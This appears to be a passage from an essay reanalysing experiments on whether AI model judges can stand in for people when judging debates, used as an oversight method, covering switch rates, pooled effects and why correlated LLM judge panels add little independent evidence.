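Whether model judges can replace people is partly an empirical question, which Carro and colleagues addressed in October 2026. They recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The judges were either people or one of eight models, from small open models to GPT-5.2.

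In the main debate experiment, where accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, 19 of the 92 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. McNemar's test uses only the people who switched, and it gives a p-value of about 0.003. Carro and colleagues report 0.028 because they corrected for the number of tests. In consultancy, where people heard from a single adviser, 16 of 80 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. A larger share of people changed their answers in consultancy than in debate, but a similar share switched to the right one.

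In two of the other experiments, each person also read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. The gains before discussion were 11 points for 127 people and 4 points for 105. Across all three experiments, 58 of 324 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. Pooling them lowers the average gain from 16 points to 10, with an interval of about 5 to 16. The pooled result is stronger evidence that debate helps people, but the effect is smaller than the one in the abstract.

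Debate's advantage over consultancy remains uncertain because only 80 people were in the consultancy group. The pooled debate readers finished 10 points ahead of that group, with an interval from about −2 to +22. Pay also differed, averaging £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate experiment. The paper describes random assignment to subtopics but not to protocols, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

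The model judges posed a different problem because they already knew most of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading anything. So Carro and colleagues also ran each debate with judges instructed to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. The next table reconstructs the number of switches for people and some of the models.

| Judges | Sessions | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
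|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate experiment | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all three debate experiments | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| People, consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 190 | 85% | 79% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 198 | 85% | 90% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
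| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned belief | 396 | 52% | 51% | 25 of 189 (13%) | 31 of 207 (15%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned belief | 396 | 50% | 60% | 46 of 197 (23%) | 7 of 199 (4%) |

The paper's title claims that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models don't. This is true of Claude Sonnet 4. If sessions are independent, people's pooled gain was 16 points larger than Sonnet's change when it was assigned no belief (interval about 9 to 24). But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much as people did (interval for the difference about −6 to +7).

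Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 gained only 6 points, but it had few mistakes to correct. It corrected a larger share of them than people did and changed almost none of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a judge who started at 41% accuracy would finish at about 66%. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.2 made only 30 mistakes, probably on unusually hard questions. When Carro and colleagues assigned it beliefs, it gained just 1 point.

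The model results also rest on fewer questions than the session counts suggest. Each model saw most debates twice, once with the arguments in each order, and the dataset has only 100 subtopics. If GPT-5.2's 15 switches are independent, they give a p-value of 0.007 before correction. If it always switched in both orders or in neither, the switches come from only seven or eight subtopics, and the p-value is about 0.1.

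For small models, the order of the arguments mattered more than their content. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B judged correctly 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. An experiment using such a judge with one fixed order would mostly measure where the correct answer appeared.

Assigned beliefs may be a poor substitute for real ones. Models were prompted to answer from a given point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and a model may resolve that conflict in ways no person would. Models' confidence also followed the assigned belief more closely than the truth. People's accuracy, by contrast, was 61% across all debate judgments and 74% on those made with at least 75% confidence.

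Using better model judges therefore wouldn't show how people respond to debates. The experiment also didn't test whether the trend holds for people, because every debate they read came from the same model. With one debate per person and accuracy near 50%, it would take about 3,100 participants to detect a 10-point change in debate's advantage over consultancy from one debater model to another.

### Why 32 model judges aren't 32 judges

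Researchers can add model judges cheaply, so they may try to make up for the judges' weaknesses by using more of them. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much this helps. They had 32 models answer questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the answers with labels from many people.

Errors that judges share don't cancel in an average, so the design effect applies here as it does to repeated answers from one person. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, the variance of an average over m judges, as a fraction of one judge's variance, is

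1/m + (1 − 1/m) × ρ

The first part shrinks as judges are added, while the second approaches ρ. On one of the three tasks, the figures from Li and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.42.

| Judges | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 61% |
| 7 | 14% | 50% |
| 32 | 3% | 44% |

On this task, 32 model judges therefore reduce the variance about as much as 2.3 independent judges would, and adding more judges could raise this to only 2.4. On the other two tasks, ρ is between 0.3 and 0.35, and the 32 judges are equivalent to about three independent judges.

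Li and colleagues also found that the panel matched the real distribution of human answers as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would, depending on the task. When they counted only whether each answer was right or wrong, the panel was equivalent to about two votes.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of a protocol, because the variance formula for human experiments assumes independent judges. If many models share a bias, such as favoring whichever argument comes first, adding more of them makes the estimate look more precise without removing the error this causes. Carro and colleagues describe their seven group experiments with model judges as independent replications of one effect, but most used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and all drew on the same 100 subtopics. Their panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than their panels of three.

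Choosing judges that differ from one another helps more than adding similar ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised its accuracy, although the replacements were usually less accurate on their own. Their tasks didn't involve debates, so judges of a debate could be more or less correlated, and researchers should measure the correlation in their own data.

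Combining many model judgments with a few trusted labels also has limits. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, using those labels to correct the judge's biases is at most as useful as doubling the number of trusted labels. That result concerns scoring models, but it covers the situation oversight is meant for, where the judge is weaker than the model.

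Model judges can still help locate a possible trend. Researchers could run them across many debaters and levels of difficulty, pick the two or three gaps where the benefit seems to change most, and run their human sessions at those gaps. They would need new questions for the human test, because chance will partly determine which gaps stand out in the model data.
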